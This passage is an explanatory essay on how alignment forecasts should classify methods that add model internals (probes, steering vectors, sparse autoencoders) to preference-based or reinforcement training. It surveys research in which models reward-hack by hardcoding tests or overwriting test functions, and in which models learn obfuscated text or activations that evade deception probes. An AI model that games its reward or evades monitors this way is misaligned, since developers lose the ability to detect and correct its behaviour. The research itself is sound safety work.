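# How forecasts should count alignment methods that use model internals inside preference-based training

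## Preference training, model internals and the counting problem

After its first stage of training, a language model can predict text, but it does not reliably answer questions, tell the truth or decline dangerous requests. Developers therefore train it further to make its behaviour match what they and its users want, an aim usually called alignment. Since 2022 the best-known method has been preference optimisation. People, or models standing in for them, judge which outputs are better by looking only at the outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones they preferred.

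A second body of work uses the model's internals, or activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes in its intermediate layers while processing text. Researchers have learned to read properties such as deception from these numbers and to change a model's behaviour by altering them. Forecasters can therefore ask whether, in 2028, developers will still align released models mainly by preference optimisation or mainly by methods that use internals.

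The forecast depends largely on how the forecaster counts methods that combine preference training with model internals. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on preferences and also uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations while it generates a response and outputs a deception score between 0 and 1. The developer subtracts this score from the preference reward. A flattering falsehood gets a preference reward of 2.0 and a deception score of 0.9, for a total of 1.1. An honest but duller answer gets 1.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.4. Training therefore favours the honest answer, whereas without the probe it would favour the falsehood.

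One forecaster will call this preference optimisation with a correction, because training without the probe would still produce a usable assistant, while training without the preference reward would only teach the model to keep the probe's score low. Another will reply that the activations determined the outcome, and that honesty is a large part of what alignment was supposed to deliver. Both positions are defensible, so a forecasting question can resolve either way unless its wording specifies which one applies. The strictest possible rule would count only methods that replace preference optimisation, and the loosest would count any method in which internals informed a step of training. Applying any of these rules requires some knowledge of how the training works.

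### How preference optimisation works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline in three phases. The developer first fine-tunes the pretrained model on good example answers. That model then writes two answers to the same prompt $x$, and a labeller picks the better one, which gives a preference pair: a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between them:

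$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of one point means that the labeller picks the better answer about 73% of the time.

In the second phase the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$ to reproduce these choices. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top that outputs a single number, and training minimises

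$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss falls as the reward model scores preferred answers further above rejected ones.

The third phase is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, writes responses; the reward model scores them; and the algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective is

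$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts. The last term is a penalty for drifting. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The whole pipeline goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It needs reinforcement learning because text consists of discrete tokens, so no gradient can run from the score back through the sampled words to the weights.

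Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model and the sampling, and trains the policy on the pairs with a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

Here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy makes the preferred and the rejected answer than the starting model did. The formula comes from solving the reinforcement learning objective analytically. For any reward $r$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, so the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted.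 Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. DPO has no explicit reward from which to subtract a probe score, so internals have to be used elsewhere, for instance in choosing the pairs or in an extra loss term.

### Training that uses no preferences

Preference optimisation is only one part of post-training, which is what developers do to a model after pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; new edition November 2026) lists two other methods. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a finished answer and raises the probability of that answer token by token, without comparing it with other answers. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards keeps the loop of sampling and scoring but replaces the reward model with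 an automated check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. In the simplest version, $r_\phi(x,y)$ in the objective becomes 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Several hybrid methods add internals to one of these two methods and use no preference pairs, so a question that contrasts "preference optimisation" with "internals" has no category for them.

Preference optimisation has also been declining for reasons unrelated to internals. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), in which Lambert and Timbers review the published recipes of leading models, reports that nearly all of them had stopped using DPO. Reward models were still used but were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes instead train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one general model. The general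 model writes its own responses and is trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. Timbers suspected that fashion explained part of the change, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had kept a traditional RLHF stage and gained a great deal from it. Lambert also notes that reasoning models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still use large amounts of RLHF. Even so, preference optimisation could shrink by 2028 without methods that use internals becoming more common, and a two-way question would be a poor way to capture that outcome.

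The stages of training after supervised fine-tuning may not do most of the aligning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models. The team tested choices in alignment dilemmas, unsafe responses, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task, and found remarkably similar results. It warns against extending this finding to other model families. The comparison also doesn't rule out an indirect contribution from preference training, because developers can use earlier, preference-trained models to write or filter fine-tuning examples.

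Developers' own documents don't settle whether model internals are used as a training signal. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training data, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, and mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra credits alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. None of these descriptions mentions training on internals, but each is only a sentence or two long, so the omission is weak evidence that developers don't do it.

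### Reading and changing activations

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to these numbers. The list for one token at one layer is a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, often several thousand. Most methods that use internals rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in this $d$-dimensional space.

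A linear probe measures how far an activation points in one such direction:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

To find the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, a researcher runs labelled texts (honest and deceptive answers, say) through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and fits the classifier to the labels. The language model's weights stay fixed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) takes activations from a middle layer and, for its linear probe, averages $w\cdot h$ over all the tokens of a prompt. Probes need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations to write its response. The best probes in that study, which used more elaborate designs than the linear one, detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

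Probes can also outperform monitors that read only text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters on the activations of Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. The network ends in the same logistic formula as a linear probe but carries information forward from earlier tokens. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a monitor in which the language model Kimi K3 read the text, with the detectors calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Such results are a reason to consider probes for training too, but one reason for caution is that probes are fragile when their inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Inputs also change during training, since each update alters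 the text the model writes and may alter the activations behind it.

Steering vectors work in the other direction: they write to the activations. Lambert describes the common recipe, a difference in means. The researcher averages the activations on texts that show a trait, averages them on texts that do not, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

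A persona vector $v$ is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. Adding $\alpha v$ to the model's activations as it runs pushes its behaviour towards the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and away from it if $\alpha$ is negative.

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of feature activations $f_i$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of feature directions:

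$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\cdot h + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\big), \qquad \hat h = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\,W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a charge for every active feature:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \kappa\sum_i f_i(h)\,\|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|\Big]$$

The penalty, with weight $\kappa$, makes the code sparse. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Many features matched a concept a person could name. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to deception, sycophancy or security flaws in code.

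An SAE feature can serve as a ready-made probe, and its decoder direction as a ready-made steering vector, but both uses have limits. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may not be described by any feature. Templeton and colleagues caution that a feature for lying shows that the model represents lies, not that it is lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector on SAE features in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, and it generally did worse than one built on the raw activations.

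A study that only reads the internals of a preference-trained model is not a hybrid. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned small models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with DPO. They then trained probes on SAE outputs to estimate what feedback the models had absorbed and compared the estimates with the true feedback, but they did not use anything they read from the internals to train the models.

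### Five entry points

A hybrid method keeps preference-based or similar training and adds information taken from activations. The places where it can do so become visible in an extended version of the reinforcement learning objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x;\,h+\alpha v)}\big[r_\phi(x,y) - \lambda\,p(h)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}(h)$$

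With $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ all at zero this is ordinary RLHF again, unless internals shaped the data or somebody's decisions.

- The data: internals help to determine which prompts, answers or preference labels go into training. This covers $D$ and also the pairs from which $r_\phi$ learns.
- The forward pass: the developer adds a steering vector $\alpha v$ to the activations while the model processes training text, so that the weights adapt in its presence.
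- The reward: a score read from activations raises or lowers the reward for a response, as the term $\lambda p(h)$ does here.
- The loss: a term computed from the activations, $\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{int}}(h)$, joins the quantity that training minimises.
- A human decision, which has no symbol in the formula. Somebody looks at the internals of a partly trained model and then changes the data, the reward or $\beta$, or stops the run.

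Reward and loss are easy to confuse because both can use a number computed from the activations. A reward is a score attached to a finished response, and the algorithm makes responses with good scores more likely without tracing how the score arose. A loss term on live activations applies far more direct pressure because it is differentiable. Its gradient runs back through the probe or autoencoder into the weights that produced the activations, and gives the direction to move each weight to change the reading.

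Real methods do not always fit a single entry point. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a lie detector was used only at the labelling step, to flag suspicious answers, so internals entered through the data. They also affected the reward indirectly, because the resulting labels trained a reward model, which was used for reinforcement learning in half of the comparison. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers a probe-based "deception alarm" would amount to the same procedure. Those labellers' decisions would still belong with the data because they concern single examples, whereas the human entry point is for decisions about the training run as a whole.

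### Four facts to establish for every case

To classify a method under any counting rule, a forecaster needs to know which model's activations the method reads, where the information enters, whether weight updates push against the reading, and what remains in the deployed model. The five entry points cover the second question. The other three need more care than they might seem to.

It matters whose activations a method reads, because ordinary RLHF already computes a score from activations. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) writes the standard reward model as $r_\phi(x,y) = h_{[x,y]}W_r$, where $h_{[x,y]}$ is the last-layer activation of a transformer at the end of the response and $W_r$ is a linear map. This is the formula for a linear probe without the sigmoid. A resolution criterion that counted any method whose reward is "a linear function of activations"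 would include most preference training since 2022, so the question would already be resolved before anyone made a forecast. A sensible criterion would depend on which network the method reads. A reward model's activations belong to a separate network that the developer trained to judge text, while a hybrid reads the model under training, or an earlier copy of it, for something that the text alone may not reveal.

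Whether a probe reads the live model or an earlier copy affects how training can lower the probe's score. If the probe reads the live model and its score lowers the reward, the model can learn to stop lying, or it can keep lying while its representation of lying moves out of the direction the probe measures, which is called obfuscation. This can't happen if the probe reads a frozen copy, because updates to the live model cannot change how the copy processes text. The live model can still learn to write lies that the copy processes as if they were true. Cundy and Gleave evaluated their detector this way, using the original model's activations rather than the trained policy's. Some methods give the model no training incentive to fool the probe, such as using it once to discard bad examples from a fixed dataset.

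The deployed model may retain no trace of the internals-based component, because a developer can delete a probe or remove a steering vector once training ends. A deployed product can also use model internals in ways that played no part in training. Kramár and colleagues report that Google runs misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, but these probes monitor incoming prompts and were not used to train the model. Released products may also use steering. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's June 2026 system card on interventions that make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to build frontier language models. According to a newsletter, Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, the means available for this include steering vectors. A forecast about what keeps such products safe would have to count these uses,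 but a forecast about how their developers aligned the models would not.

A probe can move from one category to the other without any change to its design. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe, a small network, on the activations of a frozen model and present it as a monitor for deployment. If a developer subtracted its score from a reward, the probe would become part of a hybrid method.

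## Penalising what a deception probe detects

The simplest way to bring a probe into training is to subtract its score from the reward. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* on programming tasks with verifiable rewards, which check a program by running it on test cases. If the task is to find the largest prime factor of any number, and the tests are 12 (answer 3) and 35 (answer 7), a program that only looks up these two inputs and returns 3 or 7 passes every test without solving the problem. Hardcoding test cases like this is a form of reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward measures success. It becomes deception when the model presents the program as a real solution.

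Earlier studies had directly rewarded models for harmful output, so it was unclear whether their results would carry over to ordinary training. In the environment that Taufeeque and colleagues built, hardcoding arises because it earns reward. This environment may still not be fully realistic. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) count it among those in which researchers primed the model to hack through prompting, fine-tuning or length penalties. Their own coding environment uses no priming. In it, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns during training to overwrite the function that runs the tests.

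### When honesty earns more than a hack

Let $r_{\text{task}}$ be the task reward, $p(h)$ the probe's deception score and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The reward for a response is then

$$R = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,p(h)$$

Suppose that passing the tests is worth 1, that a hack always passes, and that an honest attempt passes with probability $q$. If the probe gives hacks an average score of $p_{\text{hack}}$ and honest attempts $p_{\text{honest}}$, honesty earns more on average when

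$$q - \lambda\,p_{\text{honest}} > 1 - \lambda\,p_{\text{hack}}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda > \frac{1-q}{p_{\text{hack}} - p_{\text{honest}}}$$

If a model solves 40% of the problems and a probe scores hacks at 0.9 and honest attempts at 0.1, the penalty weight has to exceed 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, for training to favour honest attempts. At a weight of 0.5, a hack earns 0.55 and an honest attempt 0.35, so training favours the hack. At a weight of 1, the hack earns 0.10 and the honest attempt 0.30.

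The model's skill matters as much as the penalty. When Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without a monitor, every run on a hard set of problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. A probe that also fires on harmless text causes problems too, because its scores then differ less between text that should be penalised and text that shouldn't. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried a penalty based on a difference-in-means direction that also flagged ordinary text. The reward fell to zero and the run stopped at step 90.

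This arithmetic treats $p_{\text{hack}}$ as a constant, but training can change it. In the experiments of Cundy and Gleave, where the detector affected training through the preference labels, the reward was 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, the average reward for a lie is $2-3t$, which is less than the reward for a truthful answer when $t$ exceeds one third. Yet whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of several sampled answers to each prompt, lied in the great majority of cases, because they had learned to tell the kind of lie that the detector missed.

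Wong and colleagues isolated the same effect by simulating monitors that made mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to learn from them. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a penalty.

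### Honest models and two kinds of obfuscation

Taufeeque and colleagues sort the results of training against a deception probe into three outcomes:

- The model stays honest.
- Obfuscated activations: the model writes deceptive text, but its activations have changed so that the probe no longer fires on it.
- Obfuscated policy: the text itself has changed so that the deception gets past the probe. Typically the model adds a justification for the hack.

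In both kinds of obfuscation, the unwanted behaviour continues but the detector no longer flags it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prefer the word "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intention to conceal, whereas training only changes the model in whatever way lowers the loss.

A researcher can tell the two kinds apart by running the same deceptive text through the starting model and the trained one. If the probe detects deception in the starting model's activations but not in the trained model's, training has changed the activations. If it detects deception in neither, the text itself evades the probe. Representation drift is the difference between the probe's scores on the two models.

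In the example, suppose an obfuscated policy adds a comment such as "these values cover the specified cases" to a hack, which lowers the probe's score from 0.9 to 0.3. The penalty weight must now exceed 0.6/0.2, or 3, before an honest attempt earns more than the hack. At a weight of 1, the hack with the comment earns 0.70 and an honest attempt earns 0.30.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty on drifting from the starting model can reverse this. Suppose the starting model writes a justified hack in one of every 1,000 responses and an honest attempt in half of them. If a model shifts entirely to one kind of response, without changing the relative frequencies within that kind, its divergence is $\ln(1/\text{share})$, where share is the fraction of the starting model's responses that were of that kind. The divergence is about 6.9 for the justified hack and 0.7 for honesty. With a penalty weight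 of $\beta = 0.1$, the penalties are 0.69 and 0.07, which leaves a net reward of 0.01 for the hack and 0.23 for honesty. With $\beta = 0.01$, the net rewards are 0.63 and 0.29, so the hack again scores higher.

### Penalty strength and regularisation

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this interaction in their trained models, which learned honest policies when the KL regularisation and the detector penalty were both high enough. They write in the conference abstract that this combination will "reliably yield honest policies", but in the version on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation, they write that it "can" do so. The weaker wording fits the other experiments better.

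Cundy and Gleave found that the KL coefficient $\beta$ mattered most with a mediocre detector. When the detector caught around 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose, but at values below 0.05 about 90% of responses were undetected lies. When it caught around 90%, the model was mostly honest and $\beta$ made much less difference. Their reference model was honest, so staying close to it helped. They also doubt that developers of large reasoning models could regularise this strongly, since training recipes for those models use increasingly low values of $\beta$.

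A heavier penalty also has drawbacks. Wong and colleagues set the weight at half, one and two times the reward for a correct program. Weak penalties didn't stop the hacking at all. Stronger ones suppressed more hacking but also moved the model's activations further from the kind the probe was trained on. Under the harshest penalty, which had double weight and was proportional to the probe's score, the model degenerated into giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs.

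Discarding the responses that a probe flags, instead of penalising them, caused no measurable drift in the coding environment, although some models still hacked with text that the probe had never recognised. Wong and colleagues then combined this screening with a more sensitive threshold and easier questions in a medical environment, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Such agreement fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance fell by 1.2 points. A probe penalty alone had not reduced it. The same method reduced invented facts in biographies by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

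### The score as a number, or a gradient through the probe

So far the probe's score has been a plain number in the reward. As a loss term, it also sends a gradient back through the probe into the model. The expected score depends on the weights $\theta$ in two ways, through the responses the model writes and through the activations it has while processing them, so its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(h_\theta(y))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(h_\theta(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,p(h_\theta(y))\big]$$

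The first part of the penalty's gradient uses only the value of the probe's score, and the second part is the gradient through the probe. If a hack scores 0.9, the first part trains the model to write it less often, while the second adjusts the weights so that the same hack would score lower. The second part can therefore lower the penalty without changing the output.

Fel and colleagues compared the two versions on an arithmetic game in which Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt told it not to open a file that contained the answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Every version of the probe penalty suppressed this behaviour, and by the end the model honestly solved 96–98% of the problems. A penalty along a random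 direction did nothing, so the effect depended on what the probe measured.

When gradients flowed through the probe, its accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57% by update 150, little better than guessing. When the probe's score was only a number in the reward, accuracy stayed at 87–90%. Fel and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained two other models against harmful answers. To isolate the cause, they took a run that scored outputs with a frozen copy of the model and added a penalty with gradients through a probe on the live model. The original probe then became worse at ranking harmful answers above safe ones in both models.

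Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, in a coding environment with known exploits, running each experiment for 720 steps with three random seeds. Their main monitor is a small network that condenses the activations up to each token into a short summary and outputs a hacking score. When they used these scores to adjust the reward, flagged tokens lost 4 points and heavily flagged responses lost their 4-point bonus for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the models passed more held-out tests honestly than they did after ordinary training. A linear probe used in the same way did about as well. The honest behaviour may not last, however, if training continues after the probe has failed.

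They also tested four monitors as a loss term with gradients, and hacking eventually broke out in ten of the twelve runs. With the main monitor, hacking stayed low for roughly the first 300 steps, longer than Fel and colleagues had run their arithmetic game. By step 720, none of the four monitors flagged known examples of hacking at its original threshold, even in the two runs where the model still behaved well.

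The reward version succeeded, but in experiments by Wong and colleagues, most runs with a plain probe penalty ended in hacking. The probes' training data probably explains much of the difference. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their probes on synthetic examples of the exploits that the environment allowed, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on examples from other domains. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from their own environment, it suppressed hacking too. A penalty of this kind works best against misbehaviour that the developer has already anticipated.

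### Why activations drift without a penalty

A probe measures one fixed direction, and ordinary training doesn't keep the model's representation of deception aligned with it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the resulting drift produced obfuscated activations whether or not the reward included a penalty. They argue that the penalty itself encourages only obfuscated policies. Their theoretical argument concerns policy gradient methods, such as GRPO, and the formula above shows why it is plausible. An algorithm that uses the score as a number follows only the first part of the gradient, which rewards different text but doesn't directly reward changing the activations behind the same text.

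Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, studied the same problem outside reinforcement learning. Storing a model's weights at lower precision left probes largely intact, but lightweight fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The information was usually still in the model, but the old probe no longer detected it reliably. A developer wouldn't notice this without testing the probe again.

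Wong and colleagues dispute the claim that a plain penalty doesn't move activations. In their runs with a standard probe penalty, the probe scored the same text an average of 0.24 lower on the trained model's activations than on the starting model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models first found hacks that the probe missed, and their activations drifted after hacking had become dominant. Ordinary drift from changing the weights can't easily explain this, because the runs that discarded flagged responses also changed the weights but showed no drift.

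The theory and this result may be compatible. The activations that a probe reads also help determine the next words, so making innocent-sounding text more likely could change those activations in ways that carry over to the hacks. This is a conjecture, and the disagreement is unresolved. Either way, using the probe's score only as a number protects the probe better than passing gradients through it, but does not guarantee that the probe will keep working.

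### Training against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two further ways of using a probe. They chose toxicity because a text classifier can check for it in the output, which is much harder to do for deception. They used Gemma-3-1B before any alignment training, and their probes were logistic classifiers that read the average activation at layer 20.

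In the first variant the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The answer with the lowest probe score became the preferred one and the answer with the highest score the rejected one, and ordinary DPO followed. The second variant was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments with the probe's output as an extra loss term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,p(h)$$

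where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the text. Here the gradient flowed through a fixed probe. Wehner and Fritz ran both variants with one probe and with ten, and compared them with DPO on pairs ranked by a text classifier and with fine-tuning without a penalty.

Afterwards they tested the probes used in training, probes held out of training, and new probes trained on the finished model's activations. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

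| Training | Toxic responses | Original probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

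DPO with probes reduced toxicity from 23% to about 15%, and the original probes still detected it. This makes sense because the probe scored the starting model's answers once, before training, so training could not reward the model for changing its activations. Wehner and Fritz also suggest that learning to separate the answers by probe score encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. More surprisingly, the probes did worst after training that used no probe, which is another sign that activations can drift even without a penalty.

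The extra loss term had little effect on toxicity. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised toxicity from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference of three responses on the 100-prompt test. The effect was weak partly because the model was processing comments from a fixed dataset, so it could lower the score only by changing its activations on the same text, not by writing something kinder. The original probe's AUC was only slightly lower than without the penalty, and retraining the probe brought it back to 0.973.

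These results come from one small model and one random seed, so the differences between neighbouring rows are weak evidence. AUC also doesn't show whether a detector with a fixed threshold still works. If training lowers the scores of toxic and harmless text alike, the ranking stays the same but the detector stops flagging toxic text. Wehner and Fritz suspect that this happened in their fine-tuning runs, and resetting the threshold would fix most of the problem.

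### Retraining the probe

A model can still encode a concept after a probe for it stops working. In the arithmetic game, gradients reduced the original probe to near guessing, but Fel and colleagues then fitted a new linear probe to the trained model's activations that was 97–98% accurate. After a much longer run against harmful answers, the original probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not, but retrained probes still separated them well.

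Researchers can also retrain the probes while the model is being trained. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, let gradients flow through their probes but updated the probes after every change to the model. With fixed probes, the loss went to zero while the models still complied with many harmful requests. Updating the probes sharply reduced harmful compliance, but the models rarely refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless or produced broken text.

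Libon and colleagues got cleaner results for honesty when they trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes. They tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes at each layer. Its general ability did not decline, and its responses remained coherent. A newly trained probe then detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98–0.99, about the same as before training. Besides the probe penalty, the loss had only a term that kept the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmless prompts, so this stage of training used no preference data.

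Repeatedly updating a probe may push a model to encode deception in a form that linear probes cannot read. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly erased the direction that encoded an unwanted feature. When the erasures were frequent, the network learned to store the feature in a nonlinear form that no linear probe could read, and it kept using the feature. But erasure is more drastic than a penalty, and neither Fel and colleagues' language models nor those of Libon and colleagues showed clear signs of the same shift.

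The more immediate limitation is that researchers test retrained probes on familiar examples. Fel and colleagues ran old responses with known labels through the trained model, and Libon and colleagues refitted their probes on the same labelled examples throughout. These tests show whether the model still represents familiar lies as lies, but not whether the probe would catch a new style of deception learned in training, which is what an obfuscated policy produces. Testing for that requires fresh, correctly labelled examples from the trained model, and deception is the hardest behaviour to label.

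### The four facts for a deception penalty

*The Obfuscation Atlas* uses a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained, and the probe's score is part of the reward. The same probe could instead be part of the loss, with gradients flowing through it, as in Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs, or it could be used to rank or discard training examples. The phrase "trained with a deception probe" therefore doesn't specify whether the probe acts through the reward, the loss or the data.

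The penalty trains the model to lower the probe's score. If training uses the score only as a number, the weight updates mainly affect the text the model writes, but if it also uses the probe's gradient, they act directly on the activations too. The deployed model keeps the changed weights and doesn't need the probe. A developer who wants to keep the probe as a monitor has to test it again and probably retrain it. The task reward in this case came from running programs on test cases, so the method adds model internals to reinforcement learning, with no preference optimisation to supplement or replace.

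## Rewarding a model with scores read from activations

A probe's score can also be the main reward, which the model is trained to raise. This is attractive because other ways of checking answers can be expensive. A program can check code in moments, but checking the facts in a long answer takes a person, or a language model with web search, and reinforcement learning needs millions of such checks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses probes for these checks instead. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) calls the method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR) and tests it on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts.

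### From a false claim to a reward

In one example, the model writes that the baseball player Babe Ruth won the World Series 12 times. It then adds "actually, let me check that" and corrects the number to seven. RLFR trains the model to write such corrections.

The probes need labelled examples first. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, answered about 21,000 factual prompts four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out roughly five million checkable claims and looked them up on the web, and 23% turned out to be unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the repairs. Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations:

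- The localisation probe marks which words belong to the same claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates whether a replacement fact fixed the error.
- The retraction probe estimates whether the model withdrew the right claim.

These are more elaborate than linear probes. The localisation probe is itself a four-layer transformer, and the others use attention to decide which tokens matter. Each training step then runs as follows:

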